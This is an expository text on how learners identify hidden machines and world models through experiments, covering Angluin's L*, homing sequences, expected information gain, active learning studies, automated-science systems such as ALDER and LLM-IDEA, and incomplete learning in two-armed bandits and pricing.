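Angluin (1987), in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*, showed that a learner that can choose its inputs can identify any finite automaton exactly. Her algorithm, L\*, runs in polynomial time and uses two kinds of question. In a *membership query*, the learner resets the machine, presses a sequence of its choice and sees whether the lamp is lit. In an *equivalence query*, it shows a complete candidate machine to a "teacher", who either confirms it or gives a *counterexample*, a sequence for which the candidate predicts the wrong output.

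The learner keeps a table in which each row is a sequence of presses and each column is a test to carry out after that sequence. It provisionally treats two sequences as leading to the same state if their results match in every column. It learns the lamp as follows, where R means red and G means green.

1. The table starts with one column, which records whether the lamp is lit. The lamp is dark at the start, dark after G and lit after R. The result for R matches no existing state, so R becomes a second state. After RR and RG the lamp is dark, which matches the start.
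2. The learner can now propose a machine with two states. Red lights the dark lamp, green does nothing to it, and either button turns off the lit lamp.
3. The teacher gives the counterexample RGR. The candidate predicts that the lamp will be lit, but the real lamp is locked and dark.
4. The learner adds RG and RGR to the table as possible states. The lamp is dark both at the start and after RG, but pressing R once more lights it only in the first case. They must be different states, so the learner adds a column for "then R" and fills in the table.

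| Presses so far | Lamp now | Lamp after one more R | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | dark | lit | Off |
| R | lit | dark | On |
| RG | dark | dark | Locked |
| RGR | dark | dark | Locked |
| G | dark | lit | Off |
| RR | dark | lit | Off |
| RGG | dark | lit | Off |
| RGRR | dark | dark | Locked |
| RGRG | dark | lit | Off |

The names in the last column are only for the reader. The learner sees three different pairs of results and reads the transitions from the rows. For example, RGR has the same results as RG, so red leaves the locked lamp locked. RGG has the same results as the start, so green unlocks it. The teacher confirms this second candidate. Filling the whole table took fourteen different sequences of at most five presses.

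The algorithm is fast because rows with different results belong to different states, so the learner never finds more states than the smallest machine has. Every counterexample reveals at least one new state, so a machine with $n$ states needs at most $n-1$ counterexamples. The number of membership queries also depends on how long the counterexamples are. A later version by Rivest and Schapire reduces the number of queries by using binary search. At any point in the counterexample, the learner can replace the presses so far with the short sequence that the candidate treats as equivalent, then play the rest. The result is the real output if no presses are replaced and the candidate's wrong output if all of them are, so it must change somewhere in between. Binary search finds such a point in about ten tests for a counterexample of 1,000 presses.

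### The combination lock

L\* has to rely on its teacher for some machines, such as a lock with a combination of 20 binary digits. The lock opens if all 20 are right, and otherwise stays shut until someone resets it, without any sign of which digit was wrong. As an automaton, it has only 22 states: one for each number of correct digits so far, from 0 to 20, and one for "a mistake has occurred". But there are $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 possible combinations, and each failed attempt rules out only one. The experimenter needs about a million attempts in the worst case and about half that on average. Each extra digit doubles the number.

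No way of choosing the attempts avoids this, because the failures so far are equally consistent with every untried combination. If a lock has no reset and opens whenever the last 20 digits entered are correct, the experimenter can overlap the attempts and test every combination in 1,048,595 presses instead of about 21 million. A small leak of information helps much more. If the lock clicked after each correct digit, the experimenter would know the combination after at most 20 attempts.

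When L\* is run on the silent lock, every entry in its table is "shut", so it proposes a one-state machine that never opens. Any counterexample must be a sequence that opens the lock, so the teacher gives the learner the combination, which the learner might have needed a million experiments to find. L\* counts as efficient because the work of finding counterexamples is left out of the total.

Angluin later proved that, without membership queries, no polynomial-time algorithm can identify every finite automaton exactly from the counterexamples that equivalence queries return.

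Equivalence queries require someone who already knows how the machine works, and such a person is rarely available. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares these queries with random testing, which can often replace them. The learner draws random sequences from some source and checks its candidate against the machine. If the candidate would be wrong on at least 1% of sequences from that source, the chance that it passes 299 tests is at most $0.99^{299}$, or just under 5%. The result is a candidate that is probably approximately right, but not certain to be exact. A candidate that never opens the lock is wrong about only one combination in a million, which is well within the 1% limit, so it will almost certainly pass even though it is useless for finding the combination.

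Replacing the teacher with random testing allows a fair comparison between watching and experimenting. Kearns and Valiant gave their learner random examples and required only good predictions on new examples from the same source. A learner that can also choose inputs meets this standard in polynomial time. An eavesdropper who could feed the decrypting automaton any strings she liked, including ones that no encryption would produce, could therefore quickly learn to predict its outputs.

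### When there is no reset button

A membership query begins with a reset, but a robot in a building usually can't return the building to its earlier state. *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences* (Rivest and Schapire, 1989) shows how to learn an automaton without resets. A *homing sequence* is a series of inputs whose outputs determine which state the machine ends in, whatever state it started in. Every finite automaton has a homing sequence after indistinguishable states are merged.

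One press of red is enough to identify the lamp's current state. If the light goes from dark to lit, the lamp is now on. If it goes from lit to dark, the lamp is off, and if it stays dark, the lamp is locked. Red is also a homing sequence for the four-state machine whose starting state can be impossible to find. If its lamp goes from dark to lit, the machine is now in D, whether it was in A or C before. Someone who only wants to continue from a known state doesn't need to know which.

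For a known machine, the experimenter can build a homing sequence by picking two states that remain possible and applying inputs that distinguish them, then repeating this until only one state is possible. An unknown machine is harder because the learner has to discover the homing sequence while learning the machine. Rivest and Schapire's learner starts with a guessed sequence, treats each series of outputs it produces as identifying a particular state, and runs a separate copy of L\* from each of those states. If the guess is wrong, the same outputs will sometimes correspond to two different states, and eventually the same test will give two different results. The learner uses this conflict to lengthen the sequence.

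This replaces the reset but not the teacher. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* also replaces the teacher, with a long series of random presses at the beginning. If these presses take the machine through all its states, the learner has seen everything a counterexample could reveal. The number of presses needed is of the order of the machine's *cover time*, the time a random walk typically takes to visit every state. Many machines have a short cover time, but a lock does not. If each wrong digit sends a 20-digit lock back to the start, random presses take about 2.1 million steps on average to open it.

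All these methods assume the learner can return to the states it wants to test. A press with an irreversible effect may make some states permanently unreachable.

### Noise and unreliable buttons

Noisy readings mostly increase the number of tests needed. Suppose the learner misreads the lamp 10% of the time. If it reads the lamp once for each of the fourteen sequences in the example, the chance that every reading is right is 23%, and one wrong entry can create a state that doesn't exist. If it repeats each sequence eleven times, with independent errors, and takes the majority result, each entry's chance of being wrong falls to about 0.03%. Repetition doesn't help if the errors are not independent, for example if a faulty sensor gives the same wrong reading every time after the same sequence.

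Noise inside the machine is a bigger problem. Suppose the red button fails to register 10% of the time. The chance that 20 presses all register is only 12%, so the learner no longer knows which state a sequence leads to. It can instead keep a *belief state*, a probability for each hidden state, and update it by Bayes' rule after each press.

Suppose the lamp leaves the factory either off or locked, with equal probability. The learner presses red and the lamp stays dark. This has probability 0.1 if the lamp was off and 1 if it was locked, so the odds of off against locked go from 1:1 to 1:10. A second press with the same result makes them 1:100. The odds never reach zero, and each further press that leaves the lamp dark gives a new belief state with slightly different predictions. The learner can therefore pass through infinitely many belief states, although the lamp has only three states.

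### World models that no agent could tell apart

Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, extend Moore's idea to environments with randomness. They want to build the most computationally efficient simulations possible for testing AI agents before deployment. The title refers to the thought experiment of a brain in a vat, which receives its signals from a computer and may be unable to tell that it does.

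They define an agent's *interface* as the probabilities of every sequence of outcomes, given every sequence of actions. Two world models with the same interface are observationally equivalent under every policy. To see why, write the probability of a history under policy $\pi$ and model $M$ as

$$P(h_T \mid \pi, M) = p_M(o_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; p_M(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t).$$

The policy contributes the same factor to the likelihood under both models, because it depends only on the history. If the models also agree on the probability of every observation, the likelihood ratio is 1 for every history. This holds however intelligent the agent is and whichever experiments it chooses. In terms of Pearl's hierarchy, the two models agree on every intervention the agent can perform, though they may disagree about interventions on parts of the environment it cannot reach.

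Such models can differ enormously in size. Suppose a robot can either move the top card of a 52-card deck to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and its camera shows only whether the top card is red or black. A full model has a state for every order of the cards, about $8 \times 10^{67}$. But two orders with the same pattern of colours behave identically for this robot, and merging them leaves about $5 \times 10^{14}$ states.

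Merging states that behave alike does not always produce the smallest model of a machine with randomness. For example, one state's predictions might be the average of two others'. A model could drop that state and move to one of the other two at random instead, but merging keeps all three because no two are alike. Rosas and colleagues know of no general method for finding the smallest model with ordinary probabilities. Allowing negative "probabilities" makes it possible to reduce any finite model to the fewest possible states, but those states may be impossible to sample or interpret.

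The situation is better for *predictive* models, whose states contain no information about the future beyond what the history provides. Belief states are an example. Two histories belong in the same group if they give the same probabilities for all future outcomes under every sequence of future actions. This is the L\* table again, with a row for every history and a column for every possible test. Rosas and colleagues prove that merging all equivalent states turns every predictive model of a given interface into this same model, which they call the *ε-transducer*. Two agents that predict as well as possible therefore make the same distinctions between histories, even if they describe what lies behind their observations in completely different terms.

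"Simplest" can still mean more than one thing. The lamp with the unreliable button has a model with three hidden states, but its ε-transducer has infinitely many states, because each further press of red that produces no light changes the prediction. The three-state model is better for simulating the lamp, while the ε-transducer is better for working out what an agent could learn about the lamp by using it.

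A learner has practical reasons to prefer a small model: it takes less memory and computation to run, and for the actions in the interface it predicts exactly as well as a larger one. These advantages are not evidence that the environment has the smaller structure. The odds between two models with the same interface stay at their prior value, so a learner that ends up believing the simpler one must have favoured it from the start. For the lamp with the extra relay, that belief would be false. The lamp has four states, as its maker knows, although the three-state model makes perfect predictions for anyone who only presses the buttons.

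The difference matters when the interface changes. A repairer who opens the case can see the relay and tell the two versions of Off apart. If the robot gets a camera that can read suits and numbers, its model of the colours will no longer be enough. It cannot recover the suits and numbers from that model, because merging the states discarded them.

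## Choosing the most informative experiment

An agent usually has more possible experiments than it can run. The visitor in the room can take another snapshot, press the switch or wire the lamp to a battery, and has to choose before knowing the results. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a way to compare experiments in advance when the aim is to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision.

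### Expected information gain

Lindley's measure uses *entropy*, which Claude Shannon had introduced as a measure of uncertainty. If a learner gives each candidate model $m$ a probability $P(m)$, the entropy is

$$H(M) = -\sum_m P(m)\log_2 P(m).$$

The unit is the bit. Two equally likely models have an entropy of 1 bit, three have about 1.585 bits, and a learner who is certain has an entropy of zero. The *expected information gain* of an experiment $e$ is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the learner has seen the outcome $y$:

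$$\mathrm{EIG}(e) = H(M) - \sum_y P(y \mid e)\,H(M \mid y, e).$$

Suppose the visitor gives the switch, lamp and timer models a probability of 1/3 each and considers turning the switch on by hand. The lamp will be lit with probability 0.9 under the switch model and 0.5 under the other two, so the visitor's overall probability that it will be lit is 0.633.

| Result of do(S = on) | Probability | Odds afterwards (switch : lamp : timer) | Entropy afterwards |
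|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp lit | 0.633 | 9 : 5 : 5 | 1.524 bits |
| Lamp dark | 0.367 | 1 : 5 : 5 | 1.349 bits |

The average entropy after one press is 1.460 bits, so a press provides 1.585 − 1.460 = 0.125 bits of information on average. A snapshot provides none, because it leaves the odds at 1:1:1 whatever it shows.

*Optimal experimental design* (2024) shows that expected information gain equals the *mutual information* between the model and the outcome, which is the amount that knowing either one would tell the learner about the other. It can therefore also be written in terms of the outcome:

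$$\mathrm{EIG}(e) = H(Y \mid e) - \sum_m P(m)\,H(Y \mid m, e).$$

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the outcome. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the true model. These are 0.948 and 0.823 bits for the press, and both are 1.469 bits for a snapshot. The visitor is less sure what a snapshot will show than what a press will do, but knowing the true model would not make the snapshot easier to predict. Even an experiment with a very uncertain outcome can't help identify the true model if all the models give the same outcome probabilities.

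Expected information gain is never negative, but a single result can leave the learner less certain than before (*Information Theory and Statistics*, 2015). Suppose the visitor favours the switch model over the timer model by 9 to 1, presses the switch and sees the lamp stay dark. The odds fall to 1.8 to 1, and the entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.94 bits. The visitor has still learned that the earlier confidence was probably too high.

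The value of an experiment also depends on the question. With equal priors, wiring the lamp to a battery and pressing the switch each provide 0.125 bits of information. If the visitor only wants to know whether the switch controls the lamp, pressing it still provides 0.125 bits, but the battery provides only 0.027, because most of its information is about whether the lamp model or the timer model is right.

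Someone with a decision to make may rank experiments differently again. If the visitor will replace the switch whatever happens, no experiment on it can improve that decision. *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (2026) recounts how Bernardo connected Lindley's measure to decision theory in 1979. If a payment for reported probabilities rewards honesty and depends only on the probability given to what turned out to be true, then under mild smoothness conditions it must be logarithmic in that probability. Expected information gain is the expected increase in that payment, so it suits someone who wants accurate beliefs about every candidate and has no more specific use for those beliefs.

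### How much choice can save

Suppose a lamp comes on when a dial passes an unknown point between 0 and 100, and a learner wants to locate that point to within 1. With 100 random settings, the nearest setting on either side of the point will typically be about 1 away. A learner who chooses the settings can start at 50, go to 25 or 75 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Seven tests narrow the range to 100/128, or about 0.8. *Activized Learning* (2011) gives the rule that $\log_2 m + 1$ chosen examples do as well as $m$ random ones on this problem.

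Most of the saving in tests comes late in the search. If every position is equally likely at the start, the first random test gives 0.72 bits on average, not much less than the 1 bit from a test at 50. But once the range has shrunk to 2, only one random test in fifty falls inside it, so a random test gives 0.014 bits on average, while a test in the middle of the range still gives 1 bit.

Savings this large are not typical, because choosing the best experiment saves little when every experiment is uninformative. Dasgupta shows in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* that the savings for thresholds do not carry over to straight lines that separate points on a circle. Suppose a hundred lamps stand in a circle, and the learner knows that some straight line separates the broken ones from the rest. A line can cut off a single lamp. If exactly one lamp is broken and each is equally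 likely to be the one, the first test gives 0.08 bits, whichever lamp is tested. Testing the lamps in order takes about 50 tests on average, compared with about 100 for a learner who picks lamps at random and sometimes repeats one. The silent combination lock is a more extreme case, in which the first attempt at a 20-digit combination gives about 0.00002 bits.

The circle is easier if the broken lamps fill a tenth of it. The learner then needs about ten random tests to find a broken lamp and can locate both ends of the broken stretch by repeated halving. The number of tests in the initial search depends on the size of the stretch, and more precision adds only a few tests. Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman prove that choosing examples helps in the limit in many problems of this kind, often exponentially, including some where earlier lower bounds had suggested that it would not.

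The number of tests a learner needs also depends on whether it can invent its own. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) considers lines in a plane. A learner that can only test points from a given collection may need a number of tests proportional to the collection's size, while one that can construct new points can use something like binary search. In the example, suppose the learner could ask which side of the line any point in the plane is on. Very far away, even a line that separates one lamp from the rest has about half of all directions on each side, so each question about a distant point roughly halves the possible directions of the line.

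Noise reduces the savings by an amount that depends on where it occurs. If the learner misreads the lamp 10% of the time at every dial setting, a test in the middle of the range gives 0.53 bits instead of 1, and the number of tests roughly doubles. The savings shrink more if the lamp itself behaves almost randomly near the threshold, where the learner most needs to test. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) builds on a result by Kääriäinen about cases where even the best model in the class makes errors at some rate $\eta$. For some distributions of data, any learner trying to get within $\epsilon$ of that rate needs on the order of $\eta^2/\epsilon^2$ chosen examples, compared with $\eta/\epsilon^2$ random ones. If $\eta$ is 10% and $\epsilon$ is 1%, these are 100 and 1,000, ignoring constants. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1%, they are 10,000 and 100,000. Choosing examples still reduces the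 number needed by a factor of ten, but that factor no longer grows as the required precision increases.

### Choosing data and watching someone else choose

Castro, Kalish and colleagues (2008), in *Human Active Learning*, gave people a threshold problem like the one with the dial. Those who chose their own examples learned faster than those who received random ones, though they gained less from choosing than an algorithm can.

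That comparison cannot show whether the choosers did better because their data were better or because choosing made them pay more attention. In a *yoked* study, one person chooses what to observe and another receives the same observations in the same order. Two ideal Bayesian learners with the same prior would reach the same beliefs, because the likelihood of the data does not depend on who chose the experiment. People often reach different beliefs. Sobel and Kushnir (2006), in *The Importance of Decision Making in Causal Learning from Interventions*, found that people learned causal structures better from interventions they had chosen than from someone else's. They also did worse when they had to carry out interventions they had not chosen, so performing the action did not explain the difference.

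In *Is It Better to Select or to Receive?* (2014), Markant and Gureckis found that the advantage of choosing one's own data depends on the problem. People learned to sort objects that varied in two features. When only one feature mattered, the choosers did better than yoked partners who saw the same objects, but this advantage disappeared when the correct rule combined both features. Markant and Gureckis attribute the pattern to people choosing data that test the hypothesis they currently have in mind. An observation that separates hypotheses A and B can give a full bit of information to someone weighing those two, but none to a partner weighing C and D. The advantage disappears if the chooser isn't considering the right kind of rule either.

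Intervening can also help for reasons unrelated to choosing an informative experiment. In *The Advantage of Timely Intervention*, Lagnado and Sloman (2004) found that people who intervened on a causal chain identified it more often than people who only observed it. Further experiments ruled out differences in available information as the cause. The best explanation was timing, since people who intervene can tell that whatever changes next is probably an effect of what they did.

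### Looking more than one step ahead

The simplest way to use expected information gain is to run the experiment with the highest value, update the probabilities and repeat. This can fail when one experiment is needed to set up another. For example, the lamp with the red and green buttons might start dark and unlocked, with the learner knowing everything about it except whether pressing green while it is lit locks it or only turns it off. Pressing red is certain to turn the lamp on and pressing green is certain to leave it dark, so each is worth zero bits. A learner that looks only one press ahead therefore has no reason to press either button, although it could find the answer by pressing red, green and red again.

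Looking one step ahead works fairly well when every test is always available. Dasgupta proves in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* that a popular one-step rule needs about as few labels as any other strategy. This result doesn't cover the red and green buttons, because the tests available to the learner depend on what it has already pressed.

Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, tested a case like this in a simulated software project. Shipping features builds up "debt", and every $k$ units of debt cause one new bug, but the learner does not know $k$ or several other numbers. If $k$ is large, its effect appears only after much debt has built up. The researchers picked five of the 108 candidate rules and hid each in turn for the learner to find. A learner that chose actions to split the remaining candidates needed 11.2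 steps on average, versus 14.7 for one that acted at random. The random learner never identified two of the five rules.

This is weak evidence for the size of the saving. The experiment used only five hidden rules, and the average time of 14.7 is hard to interpret because the learner sometimes never found the rule. The researchers also told the choosing learner to prefer shipping whenever actions tied, which gave it the important piece of planning in advance. The lead author and several others work for Quome, the company behind the software used in the experiment. The comparison does illustrate the drawback of looking only one step ahead. A reference learner that knew the hidden rule and always removed as many candidates as possible at the next step took 11.6 steps, slightly more than the learner that did not know the rule.

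### Experiments with different costs

Expected information gain ignores price. Pressing the switch and wiring the lamp to a battery are worth the same with equal priors, but the press takes a second and the wiring might take half an hour. A simple correction is to divide the expected information by the cost. Choosing the cheapest experiment is no solution, since the visitor would take free snapshots forever. (An agent that also collects rewards has to weigh what an experiment teaches against the reward it gives up.)

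In *Functional Genomic Hypothesis Generation and Experimentation by a Robot Scientist*, King, Whelan and colleagues (2004) tested this kind of trade-off with a laboratory robot, a forerunner of the "robot scientist" Adam. Its task was to work out what certain yeast genes do. In each experiment, the robot added particular nutrients to a yeast strain with one gene missing and checked whether the strain grew. If the missing gene normally helps to make a nutrient, adding that nutrient or a later product of the same pathway should restore growth. The robot formed hypotheses, chose an experiment, ran it, discarded the hypotheses that the result contradicted, and started again.

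The method selected experiments by both their price and how well they would divide the remaining hypotheses. This cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random, and the method performed competitively with people. The threefold saving better measures the contribution of the information calculation. Random selection ignores price as well as information, so much of the hundredfold difference may come from avoiding expensive chemicals.

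### Surprise and information

Researchers often give reinforcement learning agents a "curiosity" bonus to encourage exploration. One common bonus is the agent's own prediction error, which rewards it for going where its model predicts badly. This is a good guide when the errors occur because the model has not yet learned how that part of the environment works. But prediction error also stays high where outcomes are random, even after the agent has learned all it can there.

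In the second formula for expected information gain, a learner that seeks surprise maximises the first term, the uncertainty of the outcome, and ignores the second. In the room it would prefer snapshots, at 1.469 bits of uncertainty, to pressing the switch, at 0.948. Ignoring the second term does no harm if it is the same for every experiment, for example when all the measurements come from one instrument with constant noise. The method is then called *maximum entropy sampling*.

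Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. A curious agent could then see endless unpredictable images without exploring. The television drastically slowed the agents' progress towards the goal, though some still reached it after long training. A bonus for expected information gain would fall to zero once the agent knew the channels were random, but it is much harder to compute for a large neural network.

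### When no candidate is true

The learner calculates expected information gain from its own candidate models, so the calculation can be badly wrong if the true model isn't among them. Suppose the timer model is true, but the visitor considers only the switch and lamp models and starts by giving them even odds. The visitor presses the switch twenty times, and the lamp is lit after ten of the presses. The odds in favour of the lamp model are now about 27,000 to 1.

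Wiring the lamp to a battery would expose the mistake, because the lamp model predicts that the switch will be on 90% of the time, but it will actually be on half the time. However, the visitor is almost certain of the lamp model, so the expected information gain of this experiment is only about 0.00003 bits. The twenty presses can't reveal the mistake, because the lamp model fits them perfectly. To discover that a candidate is missing, the visitor has to run an experiment with almost no expected information gain. A learner that suspects its model class is incomplete therefore has a reason to use part of its budget on tests that would be unnecessary if its favoured model were correct.

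A dispute in biology shows that the choice of experiment matters for realistic models. Cells respond to growth factors through networks of interacting proteins, and one model of such a network has 48 unknown parameters. Earlier work had suggested that measurements of protein levels over time would leave many of these parameters undetermined, however precise the data. Apgar, Witmer and colleagues (2010), in *Sloppy Models, Parameter Uncertainty, and the Role of Experimental Design*, simulated a range of possible experiments that varied the doses of two growth factors and raised or lowered the activity of particular genes. No single experiment determined all the parameters accurately, but a set of five complementary experiments could determine all 48 to within about 10%.

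Chachra, Transtrum and Sethna replied that the experiments would need an impractical amount of precise data. They also questioned the goal of estimating every parameter, because a model can make good predictions while many of its parameters remain very uncertain. Predicting the effect of a drug, for example, may require far fewer measurements than estimating all 48 parameters.

Both sides assumed that the model was correct. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, examined what happens when it is only approximately correct. They found that the selected experiments could yield precise parameter estimates and yet leave the model less predictive than before. Complementary experiments put the cell in varied conditions, which can help identify the parameters, but in some of those conditions a mechanism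 that the model leaves out may start to matter.

### Choosing by disagreement: ALDER

Computing expected information gain exactly requires every model's probabilities for every outcome of every experiment. *ALDER* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a system for discovering the equations that govern a simulated environment, uses a simpler substitute. It runs the experiment for which the candidate models' predictions differ most. A language model proposes equations, a separate program fits their coefficients, and a third component checks the results on data withheld from the language model.

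If every recorded push involved objects of the same mass, an equation that includes mass and one that ignores it may fit equally well. With twice the mass and the same force, the first predicts half the acceleration and the second predicts no change. ALDER scores each possible experiment by adding up the disagreements between pairs of candidate models, with more weight on plausible pairs. It then adds a bonus for conditions unlike those already tested, subtracts the cost, and picks the highest-scoring experiment that meets its safety constraints.

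When noise varies between experiments, the experiment on which the models disagree most may not be the most informative. Suppose two equally likely models disagree by 1 unit in an experiment where the measurement error is typically 10, and by 0.1 units in another where the error is typically 0.01. The first experiment has the larger disagreement but provides only about 0.002 bits of information about which model is right, while the second provides almost a full bit.

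Cao and colleagues tested the selection rule by itself on 182 cases in which the true equation was among a fixed set of candidates. Each method could run up to eight experiments. The researchers counted how many it needed before it settled on the right equation, and recorded nine if it never did.

| Selection method | Cases identified | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staying near the original data | 4.4% | 8.85 |
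| Random | 94.0% | 3.53 |
| Spreading experiments out evenly | 100% | 1.91 |
| Most uncertain parameters | 99.5% | 1.35 |
| Disagreement (ALDER) | 100% | 1.16 |

The largest gap is between staying near the original data and all the other methods. Random selection looks worse here than it might elsewhere because the researchers included some unusual experiments that didn't help distinguish between the candidates. In a follow-up where each method stopped at 90% confidence, ALDER used an average of 1.1 experiments and random selection used 3.1. When the researchers sampled the available experiments uniformly instead, random selection used an average of 1.7.

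The advantage nearly disappeared when the system also had to propose the equations. Over 60 cases, a single proposal from the language model recovered the right behaviour 43% of the time, and repeated revision without new data raised this to 75%. New data raised it to 85%, whether ALDER chose the experiments or the system picked them at random. ALDER's median prediction error was lower, but the difference could easily have been chance. A later comparison began from 180 shared starting points, only 21 of which led to further experiments. ALDER recovered 97 of the 180 and random selection 95, with an average of 3.3 and 3.7 additional observations respectively. If the true equation is not yet among the candidates, an experiment that separates them helps less directly, by showing that they all fail.

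Including cost in the score had a clear but small benefit. In two robot tasks with eight simulated worlds each, it reduced the average number of steps the robot carried out from 5.0 to 3.0 in one task and from 9.5 to 7.5 in the other, without changing the number of experiments. The separate check on unseen data also provides some protection against a missing candidate. When Cao and colleagues removed a necessary term from the available equations or hid an important variable, the system rejected every model it had fitted. The check protects only under the conditions that the unseen data cover.

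### When to change the kind of experiment: LLM-IDEA

ALDER ranks the experiments on its list, but the whole list may be inadequate. Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026), in *LLM-IDEA*, describe a system that looks for this problem when an automated scientist stops making progress. It returns one of three verdicts:

- **Keep searching.** The data are enough to determine the parameters of the current model, so the obstacle is the agent's ability to find the law.
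- **Run a better experiment of the same kind.** The data leave some combination of parameters undetermined, but another experiment of the kind already in use could determine it.
- **Change the kind of experiment.** No experiment of the current kind can determine what is missing.

The calculation, which involves no language model, starts with the rank test that showed the light sensor's filter and amplifier were not separately identifiable. If the test finds a combination of parameters that the data leave undetermined, the system checks whether any experiment of the current kind could determine it.

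Shetty and Braga-Neto illustrate this with a drug that patients swallow. Only a fraction $F$ of the dose reaches the blood, where it spreads through an effective volume $V$. The concentration depends on $F$ and $V$ only through their ratio $F/V$, so a fraction of 0.6 with a volume of 30 litres produces the same measurements as 0.3 with 15 litres. The model has four parameters, and 24 blood samples over 24 hours determine only three combinations of them. Taking four times as many samples or continuing for 72 hours does not help. Injecting the drug into a vein separates $F$ from $V$, because the whole dose then reaches the blood and $F$ is 1 by definition. Pharmacologists already compare injected and swallowed doses for this reason.

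Expected information gain alone may not give this warning. Each new blood sample after a swallowed dose still adds a little information about $F/V$, so the expected gain stays above zero. A learner that only ranks blood-sampling schedules can keep picking the best one indefinitely without getting any closer to determining $F$.

The third verdict is a proof only if the model has an explicit formula and the rank is the same for all nearby parameter values, as the rank test usually requires. The formula lets the system check algebraically that the predictions stay the same for every possible time and dose. An earlier version of the system did not check the rank condition and, in a test case, wrongly declared an identifiable parameter unidentifiable. If the model is a program without a formula, the system tests only a sample of experiments, which may miss one that would identify the parameter.

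All three verdicts are also conditional on the agent's current model. Even when the verdict is "keep searching", the data may be unable to distinguish this model from a completely different one. There may also be a second solution far from the first, which the rank test cannot detect because it is local. In the drug example, swapping the rates at which the drug enters and leaves the blood, and rescaling $F$, gives exactly the same measurements after a swallowed dose.

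In one benchmark of 62 systems with unknown constants, Shetty and Braga-Neto found that the initial data identified the constants in 60. Another system needed an additional starting condition, and the last, an electrical circuit, needed a different kind of experiment. The problem was more serious in a second benchmark, which grades AI systems on both their predictions and their explanations. In two of its simulated worlds, the top grade for explanation depended on a distinction that no permitted experiment could make. All 15 models that predicted accurately in those worlds failed on explanation, compared with 5 of 9 in worlds without this problem.

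There is less evidence that the verdicts make an AI scientist better at discovery. In an invented world with a hidden force, agents inferred a hidden property in all eight runs when they could observe several pairs of objects, and in one of eight when they could observe only one pair. However, the first group was told that such a property existed and also had extra tools. Shetty and Braga-Neto acknowledge both problems and describe the result as a check that the test world works as designed.

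Even when it is clear that a different kind of experiment is needed, someone still has to think of one. In a small live test, the strength of a force was $\beta q^p$, where $q$ was a known product of two charges. The agent had seen only one value of $q$, so it could not determine both $\beta$ and $p$ without seeing another. A language model had to choose between requesting objects with different charges and starting the same objects from a new position. It chose different charges in three of five attempts. In the other two, it chose a new starting position, which could not have helped.

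## Why a reward-seeking agent may never learn the truth

Unlike an experimenter, who runs tests to find out which model is right, a reward-seeking agent gathers information only when it expects that to increase its reward. Its actions determine both its reward and the evidence it receives, so it can keep a false belief about an action it never takes, because nothing in its experience will contradict the belief.

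### Two levers

Suppose an agent pulls one of two levers each round, and each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0. The agent knows that the left lever gives 1 with probability 0.5. The right lever gives 1 with a fixed probability of either 0.8 or 0.2, and the agent assigns these possibilities prior probabilities of 40% and 60%. It therefore expects an average reward of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 per pull from the right lever.

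A short-sighted agent, which considers only the next payment, pulls left because 0.5 is more than 0.44. The result gives it no evidence about the right lever, so it faces the same comparison in the next round and pulls left again. If the right lever actually pays with probability 0.8, the agent forever earns an average of 0.3 less per round than it could. This happens even though the agent applies Bayes' rule correctly and its model class contains the true model.

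A patient agent also considers how the result of one pull could improve its later choices. If it pulls right once and wins, its estimate for that lever rises to 0.64. If it loses, its estimate falls to 0.29, and the agent can go back to the left lever. With two rounds to play, trying the right lever first earns 0.44 + 0.44 × 0.64 + 0.56 × 0.5 = 1.00 on average, the same as pulling left twice. With three or more rounds, trying the right lever first earns more on average than always pulling left.

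The patient agent can still end up wrong. Suppose it values a payment next round at 90% of the same payment now. Its best policy is to pull the right lever until failures outnumber successes, then pull the left one for good. If the right lever pays with probability 0.8, the agent wrongly abandons it with probability 1/4, usually because the first pull fails. An agent that values next round's payment at 99% waits until failures exceed successes by three, which reduces the probability of this error to 1/64. More patience makes the error rarer, but as long as the agent discounts the future at a fixed rate, a long enough run of failures will make it give up on the right lever. More careful calculation wouldn't help, because given the agent's prior, every other policy earns less on average.

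Economists found this problem in pricing. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, compared a seller who doesn't know the demand for a product to a gambler at a slot machine with two arms. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, recount his result that even a seller who follows the optimal policy may never learn the true demand. Rothschild's seller chose from a finite list of prices, but McLennan showed in 1984 that this failure, which he called "incomplete learning", can also happen when the seller may charge any price in a range.

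An agent may never learn the truth even if it tries many different actions. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, a customer buys at price $p$ with probability $1.4 - 0.9p$ under one model of demand and $0.8 - 0.3p$ under the other. The best prices are about 0.78 under the first model and 1.33 under the second. A seller who gives the second model a probability of 2/3, and wants the most revenue from the next customer, charges 1. At that price both models give a sale a probability of 0.5, so the seller's beliefs never change, however many customers arrive. The seller earns 8% less than the best price would bring if the first model is true, and 6% less if the second is. Harrison and colleagues prove that two modified policies keep the total expected loss below a fixed amount forever, essentially by staying away from the uninformative price. To avoid that price, the seller has to know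 the candidate demand curves well enough to see where they cross.

### Predicting one's own path

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes how such beliefs persist among several players. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in the game, but may be wrong about what would happen if someone played differently. For example, a firm may keep its price high because it expects a rival to answer any cut with a ruinous price war. If the rival would do nothing, the firm never finds out, because it never cuts its price.

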